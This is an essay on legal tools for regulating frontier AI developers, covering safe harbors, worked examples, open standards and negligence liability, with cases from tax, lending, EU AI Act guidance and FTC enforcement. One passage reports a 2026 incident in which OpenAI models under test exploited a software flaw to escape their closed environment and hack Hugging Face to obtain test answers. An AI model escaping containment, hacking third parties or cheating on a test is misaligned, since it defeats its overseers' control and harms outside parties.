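The bottom rows of the table also deserve less trust than the top ones. With a standard deviation of 1,000, a driver who never moved would lose in court about 31% of the time, and Raskolnikov doubts that real law is ever that erratic. In nine of Calfee and Craswell's forty comparable scenarios, greater clarity did not always increase compliance, but the exceptions occurred only when uncertainty was this extreme.

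Raskolnikov varies the clarity of the whole standard. Although a safe harbor clarifies only part of it, his formula can still show when a company would use a safe harbor. Suppose a favorable ruling is worth $100 million to a developer. Under the open standard, the developer does best by spending $20 million on precautions, which gives it an 80% chance of compliance and an expected gain of $60 million net of that spending.

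| Cost of meeting the invented safe harbor | Certain gain inside it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| $45m | $55m | Ignores it and keeps spending $20m |
| $35m | $65m | Enters it and spends $15m more |
| $10m | $90m | Enters it and spends $10m less |

The developer enters the safe harbor when the extra cost of qualifying is less than the legal risk it avoids, which here is $20 million (20% of $100 million). A regulator that knows how much developers already spend can set the harbor's requirements slightly above that level and get them to spend more. If the regulator guesses too low, developers can spend less than they do now and still get legal protection. This arithmetic can't show how often real companies do only what a harbor requires, which is an empirical question.

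The arithmetic also assumes that the regulator checks compliance, so a safe harbor does not replace enforcement. If the regulator examines only one developer in ten, a developer that takes no precautions can expect to gain $90 million, and no developer would choose even the $35 million safe harbor. In Raskolnikov's model, companies likewise evade the law once the chance of detection falls to around 10%.

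### How legal advice grows laxer

Regulators sometimes keep a standard vague on purpose because they believe nervous companies will do more than the law requires. Raskolnikov thinks this belief is usually mistaken. Companies may put in more effort when the law is vague, but in his simulations they are still less likely to comply. He also argues that the nervousness fades.

Suppose lawyers advise that transferring 80% of a company's assets "should" satisfy the tax test, meaning it has roughly a 65% to 85% chance of doing so. Some deals go ahead, and the tax authority, perhaps for lack of staff, challenges none of them. The lawyers take this as approval and begin to say that 80% "will" satisfy the test and that a lower percentage "should". Clients always prefer the cheaper reading and nobody argues for a stricter one, so the accepted figure keeps falling although the law has not changed. In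 one simulation, which Raskolnikov admits is extreme, this process cuts a company's chance of complying from 91% to 19%.

He calls this part of his argument "somewhat speculative". Legal advice is confidential, so he relies on his own years in practice and on conversations with other experts. If he is right, lawyers gradually turn an open standard into a private safe harbor for their clients, and it is laxer than the one a regulator would have chosen.

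A regulator can resist the drift without publishing a safe harbor. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, did so when it told companies that they could not treat every accounting misstatement below 5% as too small to matter. A regulator can also write a binding rule. In 2004 Congress penalised companies that moved their legal home abroad to save tax, unless they had "substantial business activities" in the new country. The tax authorities first interpreted this phrase with a list of factors, a safe harbor and some examples. They later removed the safe harbor and the examples, and finally replaced the test with a requirement that 25% of the group's employees, pay, assets and income be in the new country. Raskolnikov criticises the removal of the safe harbor and examples but approves of the 25% requirement, so his case for clarity supports binding rules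 at least as much as safe harbors.

### When compliance should bar lawsuits

A company that meets a safe harbor usually hopes to be protected from lawsuits by injured people as well as from penalties by the regulator. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) ask in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* when the law should grant that protection.

In one model, a firm decides whether to undertake a project, such as a nuclear power plant, and whether to take extra precautions. Some designs are safe without the precautions and others need them. After an accident, a court can see whether the firm took the precautions but may misjudge whether the design needed them. Firms with safe designs therefore fear losing in court anyway, and some decide not to build. Society loses when they don't build because the project is worth more to the public than to its owner, for instance by reducing pollution,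 and because the model rules out subsidies.

A regulator can help by examining each plant's design in advance and limiting the liability of firms whose designs it classifies as safe. If it never mistakes an unsafe design for a safe one, the law should bar lawsuits against the firms it clears. If it does make such mistakes, compliance should still bar lawsuits as long as an unsafe plant without precautions would do more good than harm. Otherwise, injured people should be able to sue even firms that complied, but for reduced damages, which would discourage some unsafe plants without deterring safe ones.

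Suppose a plant is worth $500 million to society and an unsafe one has a 1% chance of an accident (these numbers are invented). If the accident would cost $20 billion, the expected harm is $200 million and the law should bar lawsuits. If it would cost $100 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion and some liability should remain. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection from lawsuits might make sense for a few extremely valuable medicines but not for cars or aeroplanes.

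By this reasoning, a safe harbor for AI should be most cautious about catastrophic harm, where the possible losses are largest and the regulator's tests are least reliable. The model leaves out the important possibility that a firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. A developer worth $20 billion cannot lose more than that in court, even if it causes $100 billion of damage. Fear of lawsuits would then discourage useful projects less than the model assumes, and immunity would do less good.

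In the model, accident victims bear the cost of encouraging construction. The government cannot subsidise the plant, so it reduces what the owner owes them. The main objection to safe harbors for AI is that injured people lose compensation in exchange for paperwork.

### Safe harbors proposed for AI developers

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) makes the fullest proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several competing private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one, submit to a yearly audit, and receive immunity from tort claims (lawsuits for wrongful injury or loss) over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose the immunity if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would remain liable for its own use of a model, for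 example if a system it was running internally escaped and defrauded people.

Ball argues for safe harbors by comparing AI with other basic technologies. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company. Ball argues that AI has an even wider range of uses, and that negligence depends partly on what harm a company could reasonably foresee. If a company sells something close to general intelligence, almost any human misdeed is foreseeable. Ball also objects to letting judges and juries without expertise set the first real AI safety standards in whatever case reaches them first. Lawyers would tend to sue whichever company had the most money, often the developer of the underlying model, even if another firm had deployed it carelessly.

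Under Ball's plan, someone who loses their savings to a fraud committed with a certified model could sue the fraudster, who may be abroad or penniless, but not the developer. Ball replies that lawsuits compensate people badly. Only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims, against an estimated 85% in the federal program for people injured by vaccines. But that program pays its claimants, while none of the seven elements of Ball's proposal is a compensation fund. The comparison therefore supports adding such a fund to a safe harbor much more strongly than it supports immunity alone.

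Ball can answer the charge of paperwork more easily, because an auditor would have to check what the developer actually does. Developers might choose the most lenient body. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's license, which would immediately end protection for every developer that body had certified. Ball concedes that this is a blunt instrument. A commission might well hesitate to remove protection from five careful developers because a sixth was careless.

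Ball also suggests softer versions. Full immunity could apply only to smaller incidents, for example those with less than $500 million in property damage, while larger ones would get a rebuttable presumption or no protection. A presumption could also replace immunity for all incidents, though some developers might then not bother to join. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's reasoning supports these softer versions because some liability would remain where the harm would be greatest.

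California's SB 813 began as a similar plan. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) summarised the original bill as giving civil immunity for harms caused by AI that had been certified by a private body designated by the attorney general. The law firm Pillsbury described the protection as an affirmative defense, which is narrower in practice because a defendant has to raise and prove it in court. Either way, an injured person would have borne the loss from a certifier's mistake. A supporter could reply that California then required no independent check of these systems, and that developers would volunteer for one only if they got something in return.

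The bill changed considerably in the legislature. By June 2026 it concerned a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes the version that passed in August as a framework for independent third-party assessments. The bill became law on September 9 under the title "Independent verification organizations", according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Neither that title nor that description mentions protection from lawsuits, so a developer should not assume that the law includes the immunity proposed in 2025.

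Texas and Colorado tied their defenses to a public document instead of a private certificate. The document is a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, mainly forbids building AI for certain harmful purposes, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging suicide. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

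Colorado's 2024 AI Act required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Its defense was stricter than the Texan one, because the company also had to cure the violation. But no company ever got to use the original version. The legislature postponed the act's duties until June 30, 2026, and in May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, as reported in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

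The paperwork objection has some force against both acts. NIST's framework describes how to organise risk management but sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable, so a company could follow every step and still accept a danger that most people would not. A supporter could reply that the company must also have found the problem to use the defense, which gives it a reason to look. The compensation objection is weaker here because only the attorney general can enforce either act, so the defenses don't take away any claim that the acts would otherwise have given injured people.

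The Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, proposed the most generous safe harbor. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report at release. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by either a weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

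| Design choice | Anti-kickback harbor for service contracts | Ball's proposal | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Written contract of a year or more at fair market pay | Meeting a private body's safety and security standards | Publishing a protocol, following it before release, and publishing a report |
| Proof | Contract and payment records | Yearly audit | Published documents; no audit |
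| Certifier | None | Licensed private body | None |
| Legal effect | No liability under the statute | Immunity, except for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Immunity, except for intentional or reckless harm |
| Claims blocked | Those under the Anti-Kickback Statute | Tort claims over misuse by others | Liability for critical harms |
| Expiry | No fixed date | When the private body or the commission withdraws approval | When overlapping federal requirements arrive |

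Under the bill's thresholds, a developer would have had no protection if its model seriously injured 99 people but could have been immune if it injured 100. Ball's softer version instead withdraws protection as the harm grows.

The conditions were also easy to meet. On security, the protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as how the developer protects unreleased model weights, so it could qualify without any of the three measures in the invented harbor. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify through an agreement with a federal agency that let the agency evaluate its models, even if the models did poorly.

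Critics focused on this exchange. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for so little, according to Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI defended it at the time as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. That defense does not explain why developers would take more care once they no longer faced the largest claims.

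OpenAI testified for the bill, and the bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI", Transformer reported. But in May 2026 the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill for its other provisions and that some people had mistaken its silence on liability for approval. On May 22 the Senate returned the bill to its Assignments committee without a floor vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed S.B. 315, which became law without a liability safe harbor.

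## The case for worked examples

A regulator can publish a worked example within days, while a safe harbor requires half a dozen design decisions that the regulator must then live with for years. In December 2017 Congress capped the federal deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000 from the start of 2018. Taxpayers had 12 days to pay their 2018 property taxes early so that they might escape the cap, and crowds formed at municipal offices. Existing law did not clearly settle whether an early payment counted. On December 27 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced that nobody could deduct a prepayment of property taxes that had not been "assessed" before 2018, and it gave two examples to show what that meant. In the first, a homeowner who had already received the bill could pay it in 2017 and deduct the payment, even if it was not due until 2018. In the second, a homeowner could not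 deduct a prepayment because the state had not yet assessed the tax, so there was no bill.

According to Morse and Osofsky's *How Agencies Communicate* (2018), local officials and news outlets then stopped arguing about the law in general and began finding out when each place assessed its taxes. Morse and Osofsky add that many practising lawyers read the examples in new guidance first.

Examples also let a regulator give guidance on the cases it is sure about without having to state a general rule. An official may be quite sure whether a particular update makes a frontier model "substantially modified" but unable to say how much change is enough in general.

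### Whether an example is law

In *Regulating by Example*, Morse and Osofsky go further and by default give the examples in a regulation the same weight as its general text. On the imaginary road, the regulator concluded that A took reasonable care by driving at 45 mph past a closed school. If that example has the same weight as the duty of care, a prosecutor who thinks 45 mph was careless there has to persuade a court to strike the example down. If it only illustrates the duty, the prosecutor can argue that the regulator misapplied its own law, and the court can disregard the example.

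An agency can avoid the dispute by stating how much legal weight its examples carry. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the United States, did so in its credit reporting regulation. Under CFPB's *§ 1022.2 Examples* (2023), complying with an applicable example counts as complying with the regulation, so each example is a narrow safe harbor. Each one illustrates only the issue it describes. By contrast, the examples in the federal rules for reviewing foreign investments are "for informational purposes" and do not alter the meaning of the text, according to PocketLaw's *§ 800.105 Rules of construction and interpretation*. Morse and Osofsky's default matters where the agency has said nothing. Courts differ in those cases, with some declining to treat examples as an independent source of law and others holding people to them.

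The U.S. Tax Court's *Walton v. Commissioner* (2000) belongs with the second group, although the court invalidated the example at issue. In 1993 a Walmart shareholder put about $100 million of stock into each of two trusts. For two years each trust would pay her a fixed share of its starting value, and anything left would then go to a daughter. If she died early, the remaining payments would go to her estate. The taxable gift was the value of the stock minus the value of what she kept. Each gift was worth $6,195 if the payments to her estate counted as something she kept, and $3.8 million if they didn't.

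The IRS relied on Example 5 in its own regulation. In that example, A keeps the right to 5% of a trust's value every year for ten years, with payments going to A's estate if A dies first. Only the payments up to A's death count as kept. Walton's trusts paid fixed sums, not a percentage of a changing value, but the court called this "a distinction without a substantive difference". So Walton would have lost if Example 5 was valid.

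The court then compared the example with the purpose of the statute. Congress had wanted to stop donors from reducing the reported value of a gift by subtracting interests whose value would usually reach the recipient anyway. Fixed payments to a donor or her estate do not have that effect. The statute also allowed donors to keep an annuity for a fixed term, an option the IRS's reading would have effectively abolished. The participating judges held Example 5 invalid without dissent, and the IRS announced in *Notice 2003-72* (2003) that it would follow the decision.

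The U.S. Tax Court tested Example 5 as it would have tested any other sentence in the regulation, by asking whether it was a reasonable interpretation of the statute. If the court had ranked examples below the general text, it could have ignored Example 5 as inconsistent with that text, which permitted an annuity "for a specified term of years". The court had tested examples as regulatory text before. In *BBS Associates, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1980), it held a pension regulation invalid to the extent of what one example required. In *Madorin v. Commissioner* (1985), the taxpayers asked it to strike down a single example about trusts, and it upheld the example.

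Morse and Osofsky reject giving examples less respect than the general text or subjecting them to extra scrutiny. The official who wrote the examples also wrote the general text, and the public had the same chance to comment on both, so the risk that the official overlooked something an invented story implies doesn't justify giving examples less respect. Readers also rely more on examples because they can understand them, so courts that discount examples disappoint the people who tried hardest to comply.

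The argument for extra scrutiny is harder to dismiss, because an agency can put a far-reaching rule in a hypothetical that few people will think to comment on. Example 5 looked like a small point about one kind of trust, yet it nearly removed an option that Congress had provided. Ordinary review caught the problem, but only because somebody with millions of dollars at stake went to court seven years after setting up the trusts. Extra scrutiny would not have brought the case to court any sooner, so Morse and Osofsky's rejection of it holds for examples in regulations that went through notice and comment. An agency can reduce the remaining danger by pointing out in its proposal which examples go beyond the general text.

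Morse and Osofsky's argument does not extend to examples in informal guidance, and they don't claim that it does. The IRS issued its property tax examples four days before the end of the year, without public comment. They suggest that the announcement might be better understood as the position the government would take in court. In their closing post, also titled *How Agencies Communicate*, they worry that this distinction hardly matters in practice. The IRS's view was reasonable but not the only possible one. A taxpayer could have contested it, but most will not, so a court may never review it. Most examples about AI will probably appear in similar guidance, and they may change what developers do long before a judge decides whether they are right.

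### Reading an example by analogy

Morse and Osofsky say examples can be read like precedents, provided the result fits the rest of the regulation and the statute. In practice, a reader identifies the facts the example's conclusion depended on, compares the new case on those facts, then checks the result against the provision's purpose.

In both property tax examples, the homeowner pays in 2017, but only the one who has received a bill may deduct the payment. The deduction therefore depends on whether the tax has been assessed. It doesn't depend on the due date, since the homeowner with the bill could deduct a payment that was not due until 2018. A third homeowner has received a bill but pays the money into an account held by her mortgage lender, which will pay the town in January. She should expect to deduct the payment only when the lender passes it on, because the deduction is for taxes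 paid during the year and the town has received nothing yet. A reader who checked only whether she had a bill would get this wrong, because both examples also assumed that the money went to the tax authority.

Sceptics doubt that the second step is possible. In *Bad Beginnings*, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander calls analogical reasoning in law a fantasy. As Schauer and Spellman (2017) explain the complaint in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, any two things are alike in some ways, as a green hat and a green truck are alike in colour, and we can't know which likeness matters without a rule. They cite a 1915 law journal note about a California decision that made elevator owners as responsible for passengers' safety as railways are. The note's writer found the two "analogous" because passengers in both entrust their lives to the operator, a policy reason that the court itself never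 gave. According to the sceptics, judges who claim to see an analogy are often applying an undisclosed rule.

The sceptics are right that a regulator that publishes only facts and a conclusion leaves readers to guess the rule behind them. But the regulator can remove most of this danger by adding a sentence of reasons. Schauer and Spellman also describe two defences of analogy. Scott Brewer thinks a good reasoner notices a likeness, works out a rule that would explain it, and tests that rule against the cases. A developer with three examples could sensibly do the same. Cass Sunstein values analogy because it lets people decide a case without a complete theory, which AI regulators lack.

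Careful readers can draw different rules from the same example, as two US federal appeals courts did with a Treasury example about an oil tax. Companies get a US credit for a foreign tax only if it falls on something like net income. The oil tax deemed a company's receipts to be 105% of the market value of the oil it extracted, and the Treasury concluded that it didn't qualify. In *PPL v. Commissioner* (2011), the Third Circuit considered a one-time British tax on privatised utilities that in effect applied to 225% of their profits. It reasoned that if 105% was too much, 225% was as well. In *Entergy v. Commissioner* (2012), the Fifth Circuit considered the same British tax but thought the example irrelevant, because it read the oil tax as failing for its use of assumed receipts, and the British tax started from real ones. The Supreme Court reversed the Third Circuit in 2013.

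Schauer and Spellman found no evidence that lawyers are better than other people at analogy in general. But people who know a field well notice structural similarities in it where outsiders see only superficial ones. A developer should therefore have both a lawyer and an engineer read a regulator's examples. If an example is about a retrained model, the lawyer may focus on the amount of computing, because it is a number, while the engineer may ask what the model could do afterwards.

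### Lending examples since 1981

Regulation Z, which requires American lenders to disclose what consumer credit costs, has one of the longest-running collections of worked examples. In the 1970s, Federal Reserve staff answered lenders' questions in individual letters. In 1981 they replaced the letters with a single official commentary, organised by section of the regulation. The CFPB now maintains the commentary, and lenders that follow it in good faith have statutory protection from liability.

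The regulation does not apply to credit that is mainly for business. The commentary lists factors for deciding what a loan is for, such as the borrower's occupation, the size of the transaction and the borrower's stated purpose, and then gives examples. A loan to expand a business is business credit even if the borrower's home secures it. So is a loan to put a business office in the borrower's home. A loan to pay a child's tuition is consumer credit even if a mechanic's tools secure it.

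Clear positive examples show what plainly belongs in a category, such as a loan to expand a business in the category of business credit. An experienced lender doesn't need to be told this, so these examples mainly help newcomers and make it harder for others to pretend they don't understand. Clear negative examples keep readers from applying a category too broadly. Without examples of what isn't consumer credit, a nervous bank might send consumer disclosures to every shopkeeper who borrows.

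The borderline examples are the most useful. A house secures the business loan and work tools secure the tuition loan, so a lender can see that the answer depends on how the borrower uses the money, not on the collateral. Harvard University's *Legal Reasoning* describes this practice of comparing a new case with instances on both sides of a line as a way to keep more than one purpose in mind at once. Borderline examples are also the hardest to write, and a mistake in one does the most damage, as the IRS found with Example 5.

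Some examples in the commentary show a method that lenders can reuse. The regulation requires lenders to disclose the "finance charge", roughly the price of borrowing. In one example, an escrow agent, who holds the money during a house sale, charges $100 when the buyer pays cash and $150 when the buyer borrows. Only the extra $50 is a finance charge. A car dealer that charges cash buyers $120 for paperwork and borrowers $200 can use the same method to work out that $80 is a finance charge.

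Regulation Z is good evidence that an agency can keep such a collection usable for decades. It is weaker evidence for AI, since thousands of lenders make similar loans every year, and an example about tuition is as useful now as it was in 1981. The move from letters to a commentary is probably more relevant, because a regulator approving models under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would also have to decide whether to publish its answers. The IRS, for example, removes identifying details from some of its answers to taxpayers and publishes them as rulings on the "pivotal facts". According to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2006), published rulings lack the force of regulations but may serve as precedents, while IRS staff may not rely on unpublished rulings in other cases.

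### The European Commission's examples for AI

The European Commission has already published worked examples on AI. Its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices interpret the short list of uses that the AI Act bans outright. They contain pairs of cases much like those in the lending commentary, though they do not bind courts.

One ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In the Commission's view, a call centre breaks the ban if it uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but not if it uses voice recognition to track its customers' anger, perhaps to help staff deal with them. The technology is nearly the same, so the deciding fact must be whose emotions the system tracks. In a harder example, an employer may use emotion recognition to help staff practise if the results never reach the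 human resources department and cannot affect anyone's assessment or promotion.

A reader can infer from the third example that the ban exists because an employer has power over the people it watches. Now suppose the call centre tracks only its customers' voices but ranks its staff by how often customers become angry. The system reads no employee's emotions, so the practice would be allowed if judged only by the facts that separated the first two examples. The training example suggests otherwise, because the results affect employees' careers. The wording of the ban probably favours the employer, since it concerns inferring a person's emotions in the workplace and the customer is elsewhere. But the employer would be unwise to assume that the customer example settles the question.

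The guidelines treat the ban on social scoring similarly. The ban roughly covers rating people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did. A tax authority falls within it if it picks returns for inspection using income and assets together with unrelated data, such as taxpayers' social habits. An insurer may raise the premium of a driver whose in-car device records speeding, provided the increase is proportionate. Both organisations score people to their disadvantage, but the tax authority uses data that has nothing to do with its decision.

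The guidelines on general-purpose models that the Commission added in July 2025 rely more on numbers. Under their first test, a model counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The examples then qualify this test. A model trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 operations is in scope. One trained with the same amount of computing only to transcribe speech is out of scope if that is all it does well, even though it produces text and exceeds the threshold. A model that plays chess or video games is also out of scope. Without the transcription example, a company might have concluded that any text-generating model above the threshold was in scope.

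For companies that modify someone else's model, the guidelines rely on the one-third computing criterion instead of examples. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the cutoff is 2 × 10^25, and a company that adapts the model with 10^22 operations uses 1/2,000 of that amount. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A company in Airbnb's position could therefore find out whether it meets the criterion in Europe without knowing how much computing Alibaba used.

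The legislature specifically required examples only for the third set of guidelines. The AI Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, which Article 6 defines, and gave the European Commission until February 2, 2026 to publish practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission missed that deadline and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on May 19. The draft's examples are meant to touch every area and use that the law covers, but the Commission warns that they are not exhaustive and that it may update them. Comments closed on June 23, with a final text to follow, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that a package of amendments has postponed the duties to December 2027 for standalone systems and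 August 2028 for those built into products. Companies can therefore use the examples while they are still designing their systems.

Much of the argument will be about the exception in Article 6 of the AI Act for systems in sensitive areas that perform only a narrow or preparatory task. The Act's preamble already gives a few examples of such tasks, including detecting duplicate applications and checking afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. By analogy, in recruitment, which is one of the sensitive areas, a program that detects when a candidate has applied twice should stay outside the high-risk category, while one that ranks the candidates should not. A program that merges duplicate applications and keeps whichever version looks stronger is harder to place, because choosing the stronger version involves assessing the applications.

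### Three invented examples and a fourth case

The American state acts have nothing comparable yet, even for "substantially modified", the term that decides when a changed model needs a new report. Suppose New York's new office published these examples:

> Example 1. B has released a frontier model and published its report. B then trains the model to handle three more languages, using 0.2% of the computing used for the original training. B repeats its tests for dangerous capabilities and gets the same results. B has not substantially modified the model.

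> Example 2. C trains its released model further on laboratory work, using 4% of the computing power used for its original training. C stated in its published report that the model could not give expert-level help with biological weapons, but new tests show that it now can. C has substantially modified the model.

> Example 3. Without retraining its released model, D connects it to tools for running code and lets it work unsupervised for two days instead of one hour. The model now completes cyberattack exercises that, according to D's report, it had failed, though it remains below the danger threshold in D's framework. D has substantially modified the model because D's report no longer describes the model's risks accurately.

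The first example is a clear negative and the second a clear positive. On their own, they would wrongly suggest that the need for a new report depends either on how much computing the developer adds or on crossing a danger threshold. The third example rules out both rules, since D added no training and crossed no threshold.

A fourth developer, E, has released a model with a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Scientists complain that the filter also blocks legitimate questions, so E loosens it without changing the model. E had reported that outside testers got a harmful answer in 2 of 200 attempts. After the change, they get a harmful answer in 9 of 200.

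| Case | Computing added | Change in test results | Is the published report still accurate? | Substantially modified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2% | None | Yes | No |
| C | 4% | Dangerous capability appears | No | Yes |
| D | None | Better at cyberattacks, below threshold | No | Yes |
| E | None | Same capabilities, weaker filter | No | Disputed |

One reader would argue that E is in the same position as B. In both positive examples the model became able to do something new, whereas E's model can do only what it could before. The statute also applies the word "modified" to a model, and a filter is arguably separate software. A second reader would reply that tools are separate software too, yet D had to report. On this view, the test is whether the public still has an accurate account of the risk, and the filter's failure rate is now more than four times the rate in E's report.

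The second reader has the better argument. The acts require these reports so that outsiders can learn about a model's risks, and a weak filter helps someone who wants to misuse the model much as a new capability would. The last clause of the reason given in Example 3 also favours this reading. Without that clause, the first reader's explanation would have fitted all three examples equally well.

The two could still disagree about degree. If the testers' successes had risen from 2 to 3 in 200 after the change, the difference could easily be chance, and few people would call the modification substantial. At 5 in 200, reasonable people might disagree, and more analogies would not help them much. The regulator would have to publish another example of a borderline case or set a numerical threshold.

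Example 3 also gives developers a reason, perhaps unintentionally, to write vague reports, because they must report again whenever their last report becomes inaccurate. If E had written only that it "uses robust filters", it could have loosened them without making the report false. The regulator would need another example showing how specific a report has to be.

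## The case for open standards and the case for binding rules

Safe harbors and worked examples both require an official to decide something before a dispute arises. Some people would rather wait, arguing that developers know far more about their models than regulators do, so an official who lists precautions today will probably include some that do little and miss others that matter. A list also gives developers a reason to stop once they have done everything on it. Supporters of open standards often add that uncertainty keeps companies careful, although Raskolnikov's work on legal advice gives reason to doubt this.

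An attack in July 2026 strengthened the case for broad duties. OpenAI was testing two models in a closed environment when they exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026). SB 53 specifies which incidents a developer must report, and the state said this one fell below the threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack anyway, under the state's general unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which were not written with AI agents in mind but are worded broadly enough for the state to bring a case.

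A legislature can leave a duty open by letting regulators and courts decide case by case what it requires, or by having each developer write down its own precautions and penalising developers that depart from theirs.

### Data security, one case at a time

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has regulated data security case by case for years. Its statute forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices, but the agency never issued general rules on how that applies to data security. It sued companies whose security it considered unreasonable, and its published complaints and settlements gave other companies some idea of what it expected.

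Wyndham, a hotel chain, challenged this method after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The breaches exposed more than 619,000 payment cards and led to $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC’s Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015). The FTC alleged that Wyndham had failed to use encryption, firewalls and passwords that were hard to guess, Gibson Dunn (2015) reported. Wyndham replied that the agency had never told companies which practices it required. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-funded legal group, also argued in a supporting brief that without published standards, no business could know beforehand what the FTC would consider unfair (*FTC v. Wyndham Hotels & Resorts, LLC*, 2014).

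In August 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit unanimously let the case go ahead. It rejected Wyndham's demand for notice of specific required practices, according to Inside Privacy's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC’s Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham*. Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could violate the statute. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits, so a company can compare the likely harm from weak security with the cost of improving it. The court also pointed to a 2007 FTC guide for businesses and to the FTC's past cases, and Squire Patton Boggs (2015) lists both among the reasons Wyndham had fair notice. The driver who defeated Montana's "reasonable and prudent" speed law had made a similar argument, but he was appealing a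 conviction, and courts demand less precision from civil laws that regulate businesses.

*Wyndham* helps anyone who wants to enforce a vague AI safety duty, but it did little to clarify what security the law requires. The court decided only that the FTC could continue its lawsuit. Wyndham settled a few months later, about seven years after the first breach, so no court ever ruled on which precautions a hotel chain had to take. Frontier developers also have much less to learn from than Wyndham did, because few earlier complaints address how a company should contain an AI agent.

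The FTC had a different problem with LabMD, a medical testing laboratory. It ordered the company to set up a comprehensive security program with a responsible employee, "reasonable safeguards", oversight of suppliers and an outside assessment every two years, according to Ifrah Law. The Eleventh Circuit threw the order out in 2018. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligent security was unfair, but they found that the order prohibited nothing specific and instead required LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", according to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). To punish LabMD for breaking the order, the FTC would have needed clear and convincing evidence that the company's security was unreasonable, and the court thought the agency could never provide it, as Washington Legal Foundation (2018) explains.

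Suppose a court ordered an AI developer to "maintain reasonable containment" during tests, and an agent later escaped. The state's expert might testify that a careful developer would have cut the test servers off from the internet. The developer's expert might reply that careful developers allow some filtered access because realistic tests need it. If both were credible, a judge could hardly punish the developer for breaking the order. An order to disconnect the servers from the internet would have avoided this disagreement.

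Alston & Bird (2018) traces the FTC's trouble to its complaint, which challenged LabMD's security as a whole instead of identifying particular failures. A regulator can therefore sue under a vague duty, but at least in the Eleventh Circuit it can't get an order that merely repeats the duty. It eventually has to write specific requirements, and under the case-by-case method it writes them for one defendant at a time.

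### Negligence law and the lawsuits of 2026

Injured people can also help define a vague duty by suing. Negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes three situations in which a developer might be liable. In the first, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal writes a worm using a model that its developer released without decent safeguards.

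The victim in the last case would find it hardest to win in court. Judges often treat another person's crime as breaking the causal link between a company's carelessness and the injury, unless the company could have foreseen the crime. "Foreseeable" is a flexible word, and American states have reached very different conclusions about when gun makers are liable for shootings.

To decide whether a developer was careful, a court would look at earlier decisions, expert opinion and the industry's usual practice. Breaking a safety statute is strong evidence of negligence, but obeying one is usually not a complete defense. One advantage of an open standard over a fixed rule is that a developer that did everything on a regulator's list could still lose if it skipped an obvious precaution that its competitors took. This advantage disappears if the legislature has protected developers that comply from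 lawsuits.

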